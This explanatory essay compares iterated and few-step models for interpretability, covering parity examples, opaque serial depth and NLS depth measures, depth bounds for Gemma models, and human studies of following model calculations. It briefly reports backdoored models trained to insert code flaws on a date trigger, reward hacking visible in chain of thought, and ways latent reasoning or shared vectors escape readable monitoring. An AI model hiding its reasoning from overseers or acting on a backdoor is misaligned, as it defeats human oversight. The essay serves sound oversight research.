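# Many simple steps or few complex ones: iterated models, interpretability and safety

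## Background: how a model can trade size for repetition

An iterated model reaches its output by repeatedly applying the same operation to its own previous result. In column addition, for example, we apply one small rule to each column of digits in turn and pass along a carry. Another kind of model reaches the same output by applying a larger, more complicated operation once or a few times. For many tasks the two designs can agree on every answer, so we can ask which is easier to analyse.

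AI developers can build a bigger network or let a smaller one run for longer, and the choice affects how well anyone can check what the system does. Whether more steps help depends on what the analyst is trying to find out. A person who understands one simple step may still be unable to follow a thousand of them, while a single complicated step may be adequate for someone who only wants to check one answer.

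### Layers, passes and repeated blocks

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, and training changes them little by little to improve the outputs. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

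Most current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds something to these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, write the update at layer ℓ as

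h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h stands for the vectors, and h′ is the running sum after attention's output is added. The attention module, Attn, moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Attn and MLP have the subscript ℓ because each layer has its own parameters. An ordinary transformer therefore applies a sequence of different operations, and the largest models have more than a trillion parameters.

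With weight sharing, several layers use the same weights. In the networks of *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), a single block of layers that runs three times replaces three distinct blocks, and the block can run more times after training. A network can therefore become deeper without storing more weights. Its effective depth is the number of layers applied in sequence, counting a reused layer each time. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes networks with one input layer, a block of four layers and three output layers. When the block runs ten times, the effective depth is 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44, but the network stores weights for only eight layers instead of the 44 that an ordinary network of that depth would need. Looped transformers apply the same idea to language models.

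An older form of repetition is the recurrent network, which usually takes its input piece by piece. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the standard equations:

s_t = S(s_(t−1), W_x x_t)  
y_t = W_y s_t + b_y

At step t the network uses a fixed function S to combine the new input x_t with its previous state s_(t−1), then computes an output y_t from the result. The matrices W_x and W_y and the offset b_y are weights that stay the same at every step. The state has a fixed size, and earlier steps can affect later ones only through it.

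Language models also repeat their computation at a larger scale. A transformer produces one token per forward pass, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Chain of thought is the text a model writes this way while working towards an answer, and it lets the model reuse intermediate results. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers that must answer immediately cannot solve any problem outside a certain complexity class. Many mathematical problems, including solving linear equations, probably lie outside it.

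### Parity, computed three ways

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The string 10110110 has five ones, so its parity is 1. The natural operation for computing parity is exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

A loop needs one bit of memory, which starts at 0. At each step it XORs that bit with the next digit of the input and stores the result in its place. For the input 10110110, the memory takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last value is the answer.

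A tree works in parallel. It splits the string into the pairs 10, 11, 01 and 10 and XORs each pair, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1. XORing these results in pairs gives 1 and 0, and one more XOR gives 1. That makes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 XORs in three levels.

A table does no intermediate work. It lists all 2⁸ = 256 possible strings next to their parities, and one lookup gives the answer.

| | Loop | Tree | Table |
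|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores, for 8 bits | one XOR rule and one bit of state | 7 XORs | 256 rows |
| Steps in sequence, for 8 bits | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| What it stores, for 64 bits | the same rule and the same bit | 63 XORs | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows |
| Steps in sequence, for 64 bits | 64 | 6 | 1 |

The loop works because, after t steps, the memory bit equals the parity of the first t digits. This holds before the loop starts, since a string of no digits has no ones and the memory is 0. If it holds after some step, it holds after the next, because a 0 leaves both the parity and the memory unchanged and a 1 flips both. So it holds for strings of every length, including strings nobody has tested. Computer scientists call such a statement an invariant. In their survey *Loop invariants* (2012), Furia, Meyer and Velder claim that understanding an existing loop requires understanding its invariant.

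The table has no such shortcut. Flipping any one digit of the input flips the parity, so no two neighbouring rows can merge into a shorter rule such as "if the string begins with 101, answer 1". Someone who suspects the table computes parity would have to read all 256 rows to be sure, and would still learn nothing about strings of nine digits.

The tree takes fewer steps than the loop but is about as easy to understand, because one statement also covers all its parts: each XOR holds the parity of the digits beneath it. The loop and the tree both use a single rule throughout and have meaningful intermediate values, while the table has neither property. The number of steps alone therefore does not explain why the table is harder to understand.

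### What trained networks do with the same task

A trained network has to learn its own rule, which is rarely this tidy. Graves notes that parity is trivial for a recurrent network that receives one digit at a time, since it only needs an internal switch. For a shallow network that receives the whole string at once, the number of distinct input patterns grows exponentially with the number of digits. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) makes the same point for strings of 64 digits. Graves tested the harder version, using vectors of 64 elements and a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. With only one pass, the network got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. When it could run the same layer repeatedly on the same input, with a small penalty for each extra pass, the average error fell below 5%.

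Repetition clearly helped, but the network may not have learned the textbook loop. Graves speculates that a higher penalty per pass leads networks to compute the parity of larger chunks and then combine the results, which would be a method between the loop and the tree. In *Grid Long Short-Term Memory* (2015), networks that received the whole string needed more layers for longer strings, but the number of layers grew more slowly than the number of digits, which suggests that the networks processed more than one digit per step.

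Schwarzschild and colleagues examined the steps themselves by training networks to output the running parity at every position of 32-digit strings, then testing them on 40-digit strings. At an effective depth of 44 layers, networks with shared weights solved 31% of the longer strings, and ordinary networks solved 25%. With extra rounds at test time, the networks with shared weights could solve more than 90%. In a representative run, the early positions settled first and the later ones followed, much as in the loop. But the network finished 40 positions in 11 rounds, so it must have handled several at a time. It had learned a method that usually works, not an invariant like the loop's, which guarantees the right answer at every length.

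### Recovering the algorithm and giving reasons

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm inside a network, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program into readable source code. The term is used loosely. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses. The strictest requires claims about causal mechanisms inside the network, and it is the only one that describes a distinct task. The broadest covers all AI interpretability research.

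Explainability instead aims to give a person reasons for an output. Such reasons leave out most of what caused it. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a complete account of a complex system would be burdensome, and people settle for the causes closest to the outcome. One common technique, input attribution, estimates which parts of an input most influenced the output, but Barez and colleagues point out that it does not reveal how the network used those parts. For parity, the result would be nearly useless because every digit matters equally.

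Testing the outputs does not show which algorithm the loop uses either. Suppose the loop used the opposite of XOR and returned 1 when its two bits match. After an even number of steps the inversions cancel, so this second loop gives the right parity for all 256 strings of eight digits, but it is wrong for every string of nine. We can't tell the two loops apart by testing them on eight digits, but we can see the difference immediately by reading their rules. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical behaviour may rely on radically different computations, one robust and the other brittle.

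### Four goals of analysis

"Easier to analyse" has no single meaning, since analysts want at least four different things.

Some people want to explain a single decision, while others want to recover the algorithm, an account that holds across inputs. For the string 10110110, the table explains the decision with a single row, which is quick to check but gives no further reason for the answer, and the loop provides a trace of eight values. Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction for language models, between work that traces how a model handled one query and work that looks for the components behind a whole capability, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second.

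Researchers can sometimes detect misbehaviour without knowing how a model produces it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In later work, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Readable steps can also reveal misbehaviour. In a Google DeepMind study, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, often shows up only in the chain of thought.

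Parity is a small example of why design matters for detecting tampering. If someone tampers with one row of the table, the other 255 rows stay correct, and only a reader who reaches that row will notice. A loop with one bit of memory and a fixed rule can't be altered for one string alone, because its rule covers only four cases (two values of the memory, two of the next digit), and changing any one of them produces wrong answers for 127 or 128 of the 256 strings.

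Proving a property is the most demanding goal. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, but Barez and colleagues stress that such tests cannot verify its absence or support guarantees about untested inputs. The loop's invariant does provide such a guarantee. Nothing comparable is available for large networks, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that even mechanistic explanations often capture only part of the computation.

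### Reading the states between steps

Engels and colleagues split transparency into two components that apply well to iterated models. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of a model's intermediate state. Algorithmic transparency is whether those snapshots are enough to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

The first can fail even in a machine as simple as the inverted loop. After every odd step, its memory holds the opposite of the parity so far, so a reader who assumes the bit is the parity will be wrong half the time. The second can fail in DiffusionGemma, the model that Engels and colleagues study, which starts from a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block. Any token can change at any step, and later words can influence earlier ones, so a person may be able to read every draft and still be unable to tell which words led to which.

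### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing many simple steps with few complex ones is fair only if the output or the capability stays the same. The 44-layer test instead compared networks of equal depth, and those that shared weights solved more of the strings. That makes it a reasonable test of which design learns better but a poor test of which is easier to analyse, because a network that can do more may also need a longer explanation.

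Models with the same capability can still differ in the complexity of each step, the number of steps, and the form of the state passed between steps. These differences are easy to confuse. Graves used the same weights for every extra pass so that adding steps would not also add parameters.

The form of the state is the easiest of these to overlook. In the parity loop it was a single bit. In a chain of thought it is text, and in many other repeated networks it is a vector that people can't easily interpret. This is why researchers measure opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between states that people can read. The loop's resistance to tampering also depended on its small state. With a few more bits of memory, a loop could track whether the input so far matches one chosen string and give a wrong answer for that string alone. It would still apply one fixed rule eight times, and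 an inspector who tested a few other strings would find nothing wrong.

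## Measuring step size and hidden depth

In the parity example we could count what each design stored and how many steps it took in sequence. A language model is harder to measure, because its layers contain several kinds of operation and do much of their work in parallel. Computer science has more general measures of both quantities.

### Description length and running time

The description length of an object, such as a table of answers, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This can be much less than the amount a machine stores. The 256-row parity table has a short description because a program can run the loop on every possible string and print the results. A table of 256 answers chosen by coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Description length limits how simple an explanation could be, but it doesn't measure how easy that explanation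 is to find. Someone who sees the parity table without knowing the rule can't use its short description.

A short program can also take a long time to run. In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett combined program length and running time in a measure he called logical depth, roughly the time that the shortest program for an object, or one nearly as short, needs to print it. A string of a million zeros is shallow because its short program runs quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, apply the idea to chain of thought, treating the number of steps a model may write as a cap on its sequential work. On running-sum tasks, accuracy stayed flat while the cap was too low and rose once the cap matched the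 depth the task required. They also found that deleting steps did much harm only in some cases, so a long chain of thought may contain less sequential work than its length suggests.

No general procedure can find the shortest program for an object, so nobody can calculate the description length or logical depth of a large network. The number of parameters gives a crude upper limit on description length. Researchers have used circuits to study sequential work, because useful upper limits are easier to get for them.

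### The depth of a circuit

A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never lead back to an earlier gate. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. With one processor per gate, depth is also the time the computation takes, because gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. The parity tree for eight digits has seven gates but a depth of 3.

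Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuits to define the depth of a neural network. They allow two kinds of gate: an associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, and a function of one number that is smooth or consists of smooth pieces. All numbers have the same fixed precision. If f is the function that the network computes, then

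Depth(f) = min_C max_P Length(P)

Here C ranges over circuits that compute f, and P ranges over paths through C. The maximum is the length of the longest path in a given circuit, and the minimum is the smallest such length across all the circuits. Depth is therefore a property of the function and doesn't depend on which program computes it. The parity loop and the parity tree compute the same function, and the tree has depth 3 for eight digits, so the function's depth is at most 3.

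The definition also limits the size of C, which may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a lookup table could make any computation shallow. A circuit can store the answer to each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs and select the right one in about n levels (two-input gates have to narrow down the rows in stages), however long the original computation took. The limit excludes these tables because their size is exponential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that other artificial shortcuts may exist, and suggest that people making practical decisions could consider only circuits that experts judge reasonable.

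Depth matters because complexity theorists widely believe that some problems have efficient step-by-step solutions but no shallow circuits of reasonable size. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. But the theory describes how the required depth grows with problem size, and doesn't identify the depth at which hidden planning becomes possible in a particular model.

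### Marking the states people can read

Opaque serial depth applies this definition to the stretches between readable states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model's whole run as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every forward pass and wires that carry each output token into the later copies. The analyst marks some nodes of the circuit as readable, including the overall inputs and outputs. Each readable node u is then a function f_u of other readable nodes, with only unreadable computation in between, and

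opaque serial depth = max_u Depth(f_u)

Every token in an ordinary chain of thought is readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, no matter how many tokens the model writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth. Such systems can do a lot of sequential work but must put intermediate results where people can read them.

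In the parity loop, the opaque serial depth depends heavily on which values we mark as readable. If we mark the memory bit, each value is one XOR away from the one before it, so the depth is 1 for strings of any length. If we mark only the input and the final answer, the best bound we have is the depth of the tree, which grows with the length of the string.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' algorithm uses the circuit formed by the network's own operations. From each readable node, it follows every path backwards until it reaches another readable node. Each operation's total is its own depth plus the largest total among the operations that supply its inputs. The bound is the largest total for any starting node. A simple operation on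 one or two numbers has depth 1. A sum of n numbers has depth ⌈log₂ n⌉ (rounded up to a whole number), because adding in pairs halves the count at each level.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

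- In the first hidden layer, each unit has only one input, so it needs one multiplication and one ReLU: 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs in parallel, adds the four products in two levels and applies a ReLU: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output unit multiplies and adds but has no ReLU: 1 + 2 = 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Widening both hidden layers of this network to eight units raises the number of weights from 24 to 80, but the bound only rises to 2 + 5 + 4 = 11. Running the second hidden layer ten times in the original network keeps the number of weights at 24 and raises the bound to 2 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 45. Replacing the repeated layer with ten different layers would also give 45. Opaque serial depth therefore doesn't distinguish between repeating one simple rule and applying ten unrelated ones, although that difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to recover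 the algorithm.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google DeepMind, treating tokens as the only readable nodes. Each model's name gives its approximate number of parameters in billions, and T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
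| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The maximum text length is about 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others. In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to a 512-token window, and each adds 169 to the depth. The other four layers attend to the whole text, and each adds 181 at maximum length. Converting tokens to vectors, the final rescaling, and converting vectors to token scores add another 48, for a total of 4,490. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of the added size went into width.

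Calculating the bounds by hand can take several hours per design, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does it in seconds. Its bounds for these models are 27–29% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it follows the operations as the code lists them and misses some simplifications, such as folding the addition of a constant into a larger sum.

### How depth grows in different designs

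Growth formulas are more useful than exact counts for designs that nobody has built at scale. In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of entries in each vector, and K the number of latent reasoning steps, which pass on vectors instead of text. The notation O(...) gives the growth rate without constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
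|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | O(L (log T + log D)) |
| Network with recurrent layers | O((L + T) log D) |
| Transformer with a latent chain of thought | O(L K (log T + log D)) |

In a transformer, attention has to sum over all T tokens, which takes log₂ T levels per layer. Doubling the length of the text adds only one level to each layer.

A recurrent layer passes an unreadable state from each token to the next. A hidden path through the network can therefore move up a layer or across to the next token, but never back down. With L layers and T tokens, it can make at most L moves up and T moves across, so the bound is L + T rather than L × T. In a long text, T is much larger than L, so doubling the length of the text nearly doubles the bound.

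With a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer without choosing a token. A hidden path can then run through all the layers once per latent step, so the depth of a forward pass is multiplied by the number of latent steps. The formula assumes that people can't read these vectors, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logit lens, which reads an internal vector as a prediction over the model's vocabulary, could make them readable. If a model can also store such vectors in a memory that persists between queries, L, T and D no longer limit opaque serial depth.

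A recurrent design can be much shallower than it looks. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, usually passes a hidden state from token to token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note that an equivalent parallel calculation adds only a logarithmic factor to the depth. They therefore rate Mamba as moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even when Mamba runs one token at a time. Similarly, the parity tree is a shallower equivalent of the parity loop.

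### Redwood's rule for readable text

Sheffield and colleagues did this work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They use a version of opaque serial depth that they call NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth, and their main addition is a rule for deciding which nodes count as readable. The rule has three conditions:

- The node's outputs must start from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate material that people can understand. Code, images and audio count as well as text.
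- The node must not produce new kinds of output. Nearly all its possible tokens must have got their meaning from pre-training, apart from a few with a meaning that people have assigned, such as an end-of-text marker.
- Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its internal vectors.

Sheffield and colleagues note that, as a consequence, training must not send gradients, the signals that determine how each weight changes, back through the node from later parts of the network. These gradients could turn the node's outputs into whatever is most useful to the next layer, regardless of what the outputs mean to people. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its results, is compatible with the rule because it doesn't send gradients back through the node. A developer can therefore work out a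 model's NLS depth before training it, from the architecture, the training recipe and how the model will be run.

The circuits also differ in that a gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. This fixed limit applies to a single model, whereas a polynomial limit is only meaningful for a family of ever larger networks.

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

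NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

This formula applies when every layer attends to the whole text, the inner layer of each MLP is four times as wide as d, and each attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention module) works with about 128 numbers. Its constant is 17 instead of the 8 in the more general formula, because the 128 numbers per head add log₂ 128 = 7 and the fourfold MLP width adds log₂ 4 = 2.

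Take a transformer with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a text of 2²⁰ tokens, or about a million:

60 × (4 × 13 + 20 + 17) = 60 × 89 = 5,340

A looped transformer that runs the same 60 layers eight times before producing each token has a hidden depth of 8 × 5,340 = 42,720, the same as an ordinary transformer with 480 layers. Doubling the width without looping would increase hidden depth by less than 5%, from 5,340 to 60 × 93 = 5,580, although the main weight matrices would become about four times as large. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning leaves hidden depth at 5,340, while 1,000 latent steps would raise it to 5.34 million.

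Sharing one cache across rounds of the loop is a small change that can matter even more. A transformer's cache stores vectors from earlier tokens for attention to use. With a shared cache, the first round for a new token can read vectors from the last round for the previous token, so a hidden path can run through all the rounds of one token and on into the next. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that NLS depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens, as it does in a latent chain of thought.

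### Width, legibility and disputed states

Both versions of the measure count hidden work done in sequence but largely miss hidden work done in parallel. A hundred networks working side by side and combining their results at the end would be only slightly deeper than one. In an earlier version of the work, Redwood Research suggests also tracking the largest amount of computation in any group of models that exchange information without readable text. This amount would rise sharply if a swarm of AI agents started to share internal vectors, even if the swarm's depth hardly changed.

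A low figure also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the states in between. The inverted parity loop has an opaque serial depth of 1 if we mark its one-bit memory as readable, but that bit is easy to misread. NLS depth has the same weakness by design. If reinforcement learning gradually garbles a model's chain of thought, the tokens still count as readable, because a rule that depended on the finished text couldn't be applied before training. Neither version measures algorithmic transparency, either. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a diffusion model's draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", and a reader of the drafts can't tell why.

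The choice of which nodes count as readable can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. In some recent designs, the model passes on a weighted mixture of several possible tokens at each step instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think these mixtures should count as readable, since they consist of familiar tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues exclude them because the mixtures didn't acquire a meaning in pre-training. For a chain of 1,000 mixtures, the two choices give results that differ by a factor of about 1,000 for the same model. Engels and colleagues met the same problem with DiffusionGemma, whose bound changes by a factor of about 26 depending on whether the vectors between its steps count as readable.

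One alternative rule, discussed by Sheffield and colleagues, counts any sufficiently small output as readable. This is easy to check, but it would count a private vocabulary of meaningless tokens as readable. Another alternative is to replace the reasoning text with paraphrases and test whether the model performs as well as before. If it does, it probably wasn't relying on a hidden code in the wording. This test is closer to what a safety team wants to know, but nobody can run it until the model exists. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the figure will guide decisions about building a model or assess a finished one.

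### Upper bounds and the mixture-of-experts puzzle

Gemma 3 1B has at least three published bounds on its depth: 5,728 from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program, 4,490 from their hand calculation, and 1,954 from Redwood Research's method. Redwood Research's bound is lower because its more powerful gates can combine a multiplication with an addition and handle two 16-bit numbers at once, and because it runs some operations in parallel that the hand calculation places in sequence. Bounds from different methods therefore can't show which of two models is deeper.

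Even a single method can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers runs two long rescaling procedures. Each procedure adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200, but works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain any hidden reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition of NLS depth.

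Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The experts sit side by side, so they add parameters without adding layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token, and got a bound of 4,096. The same program gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones.

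Their comparison didn't isolate the effect of the experts, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a text of its maximum length. By the hand formula, cutting Gemma's text to 512 tokens would lower its bound by only 16 × 8 = 128, but scaling Gemma's 11,268 down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, which removes roughly two thirds of the gap. Some of the rest may come from other features, such as the extra rescaling operations in Gemma's layers.

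Later results seem to point the other way. Engels and colleagues applied the same program to the Gemma 4 family, using a 256,000-token text for every model. The program gave 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the larger, 31-billion-parameter dense model.

The reason is that the code sorts the tokens by expert to work efficiently, then restores their original order after the experts have processed them. With N tokens and K experts, the sort adds a term to the program's bound that grows as L log²(N²K), which becomes large for long texts. Since the sort only saves time and is later reversed, a circuit could send each token to its experts without sorting, and Engels and colleagues leave the term out of their growth formulas.

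The 21,235 figure is still a valid but loose upper bound, and the model's real depth could be well below 13,750. The Gemma 4 figures therefore don't refute the expectation that mixture-of-experts models are shallower, though the earlier test doesn't establish it either. A fair test would give both models the same number of layers and length of text, and use a program that leaves out the sort.

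## What people can follow and what explanations cost to compute

A model with low opaque serial depth exposes its intermediate results, but people may still be unable to follow them. Researchers have tested how well people follow such results, first with small models such as decision trees and more recently with chains of thought. Others have studied how long a computer needs to answer exact questions about a model's decisions. The two approaches sometimes lead to different conclusions about which models are easy to explain.

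### Large models with short paths

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this definition separately limits the model's total size and the computation needed for a single prediction.

His example is the decision tree, which applies a yes-or-no test to the input at each branch and outputs a prediction at the end of the path. A full tree with 20 levels of tests contains 1,048,575 tests, but each prediction uses only 20 of them. A person could trace one prediction in a few minutes but would never get through the whole tree. Each extra level doubles the size of the tree and adds one test to the path.

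By contrast, the parity loop's single rule fits on one line, but the work for one prediction grows with the length of the input, so applying the rule by hand to a million digits would be impractical.

Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still use his definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, keeps decision trees simulatable by capping their depth. This limits both quantities, because a tree with d levels of questions has paths of at most d questions and at most 2^d endpoints.

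### How many operations people can carry out

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to each run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and turns the total into a yes or no) and a very small neural network. Participants then had to predict each model's answer if one input changed slightly. For the logistic regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full effort.

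| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question, so the 54% for neural networks is statistically no better than chance. Each step in the network was easy, since participants did the same kind of multiplication and addition as in the logistic regression, one page per layer. But they had more of it to do, and some needed over half an hour.

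Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performed. They counted 17 for a path through five branches of a decision tree and 32 for a path through ten. People took longer as the count rose with all three models, but accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. The other two models covered narrow ranges of counts that didn't overlap, so it's hard to separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model. For the same reason, their suggestion that people struggle beyond about 100 operations is tentative.

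We would expect accuracy to decline somewhat with length, because each operation adds another chance of error. Someone who performs each operation correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 100 operations without an error only 37% of the time. In the parity loop, a single error reverses the final answer.

### The cost of naming intermediate results

A long calculation may be easier to follow if it is broken into small steps and each intermediate result has a name. The related studies *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with written rules. Participants read rules that supposedly described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.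 A rule set might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" and then use "windy" in a later rule, or it might write out the full phrase wherever it applied.

Narayanan and colleagues asked 600 people to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Lage and colleagues asked 900 people to do the same, and also to predict the recommendation and judge whether a changed input would alter the verdict. The estimates below are changes in response time, given as a range where the food and medical versions differed.

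| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds slower | about 1 second slower |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds slower | about 6 seconds slower |
| One more repetition of the input terms | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds slower | no reliable effect |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | 12 to 15 seconds faster | 8 to 13 seconds faster |

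People were faster with fewer, longer lines than with more, simpler ones, although both teams had expected names to help. Accuracy changed little in either study, so the extra complexity mostly slowed people down. Both teams told participants to put accuracy first and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 and 367 people.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that smaller steps are always easier for people to follow, but it comes from very short chains. The rule sets in the later study had at most five new concepts, and each name appeared only twice after its definition, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. The parity loop introduces one concept, the parity so far, and uses it at every step. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. They also suspect that the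 named concepts made their rules harder to scan. If so, highlighting the relevant terms might remove the disadvantage.

People also took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed input than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Following one calculation is therefore weak evidence that someone understands how the model would behave on a different input.

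### Visible calculations and missed errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can follow a model notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its prediction alone or its weights as well. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

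In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights. Each of the eight contributions was a single multiplication, but showing all of them seems to have made the model's predictions harder to guess.

The test of error detection used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and didn't use the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights could have spotted the cause, but they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see them. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

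The later experiments suggest that people were overloaded. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the weights became better at correcting its mistakes. When the researchers added a note about the unusual combination of rooms, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and an engineer with time to study eight weights might do better. Still, a reviewer who doesn't know where to look in a long, fully visible calculation is in a similar position to the participants who missed the extra bathrooms.

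### Following a chain of thought

Those studies used models that fit on a page. A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, and its steps are sentences, which people already know how to read. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentence had led a model to write a later one.

The researchers took reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 primary-school maths problems. To find which sentences influenced later ones, they deleted an earlier sentence, kept the rest and had the model regenerate the next sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, in each of which they had to pick the one sentence out of four that had influenced a later sentence.

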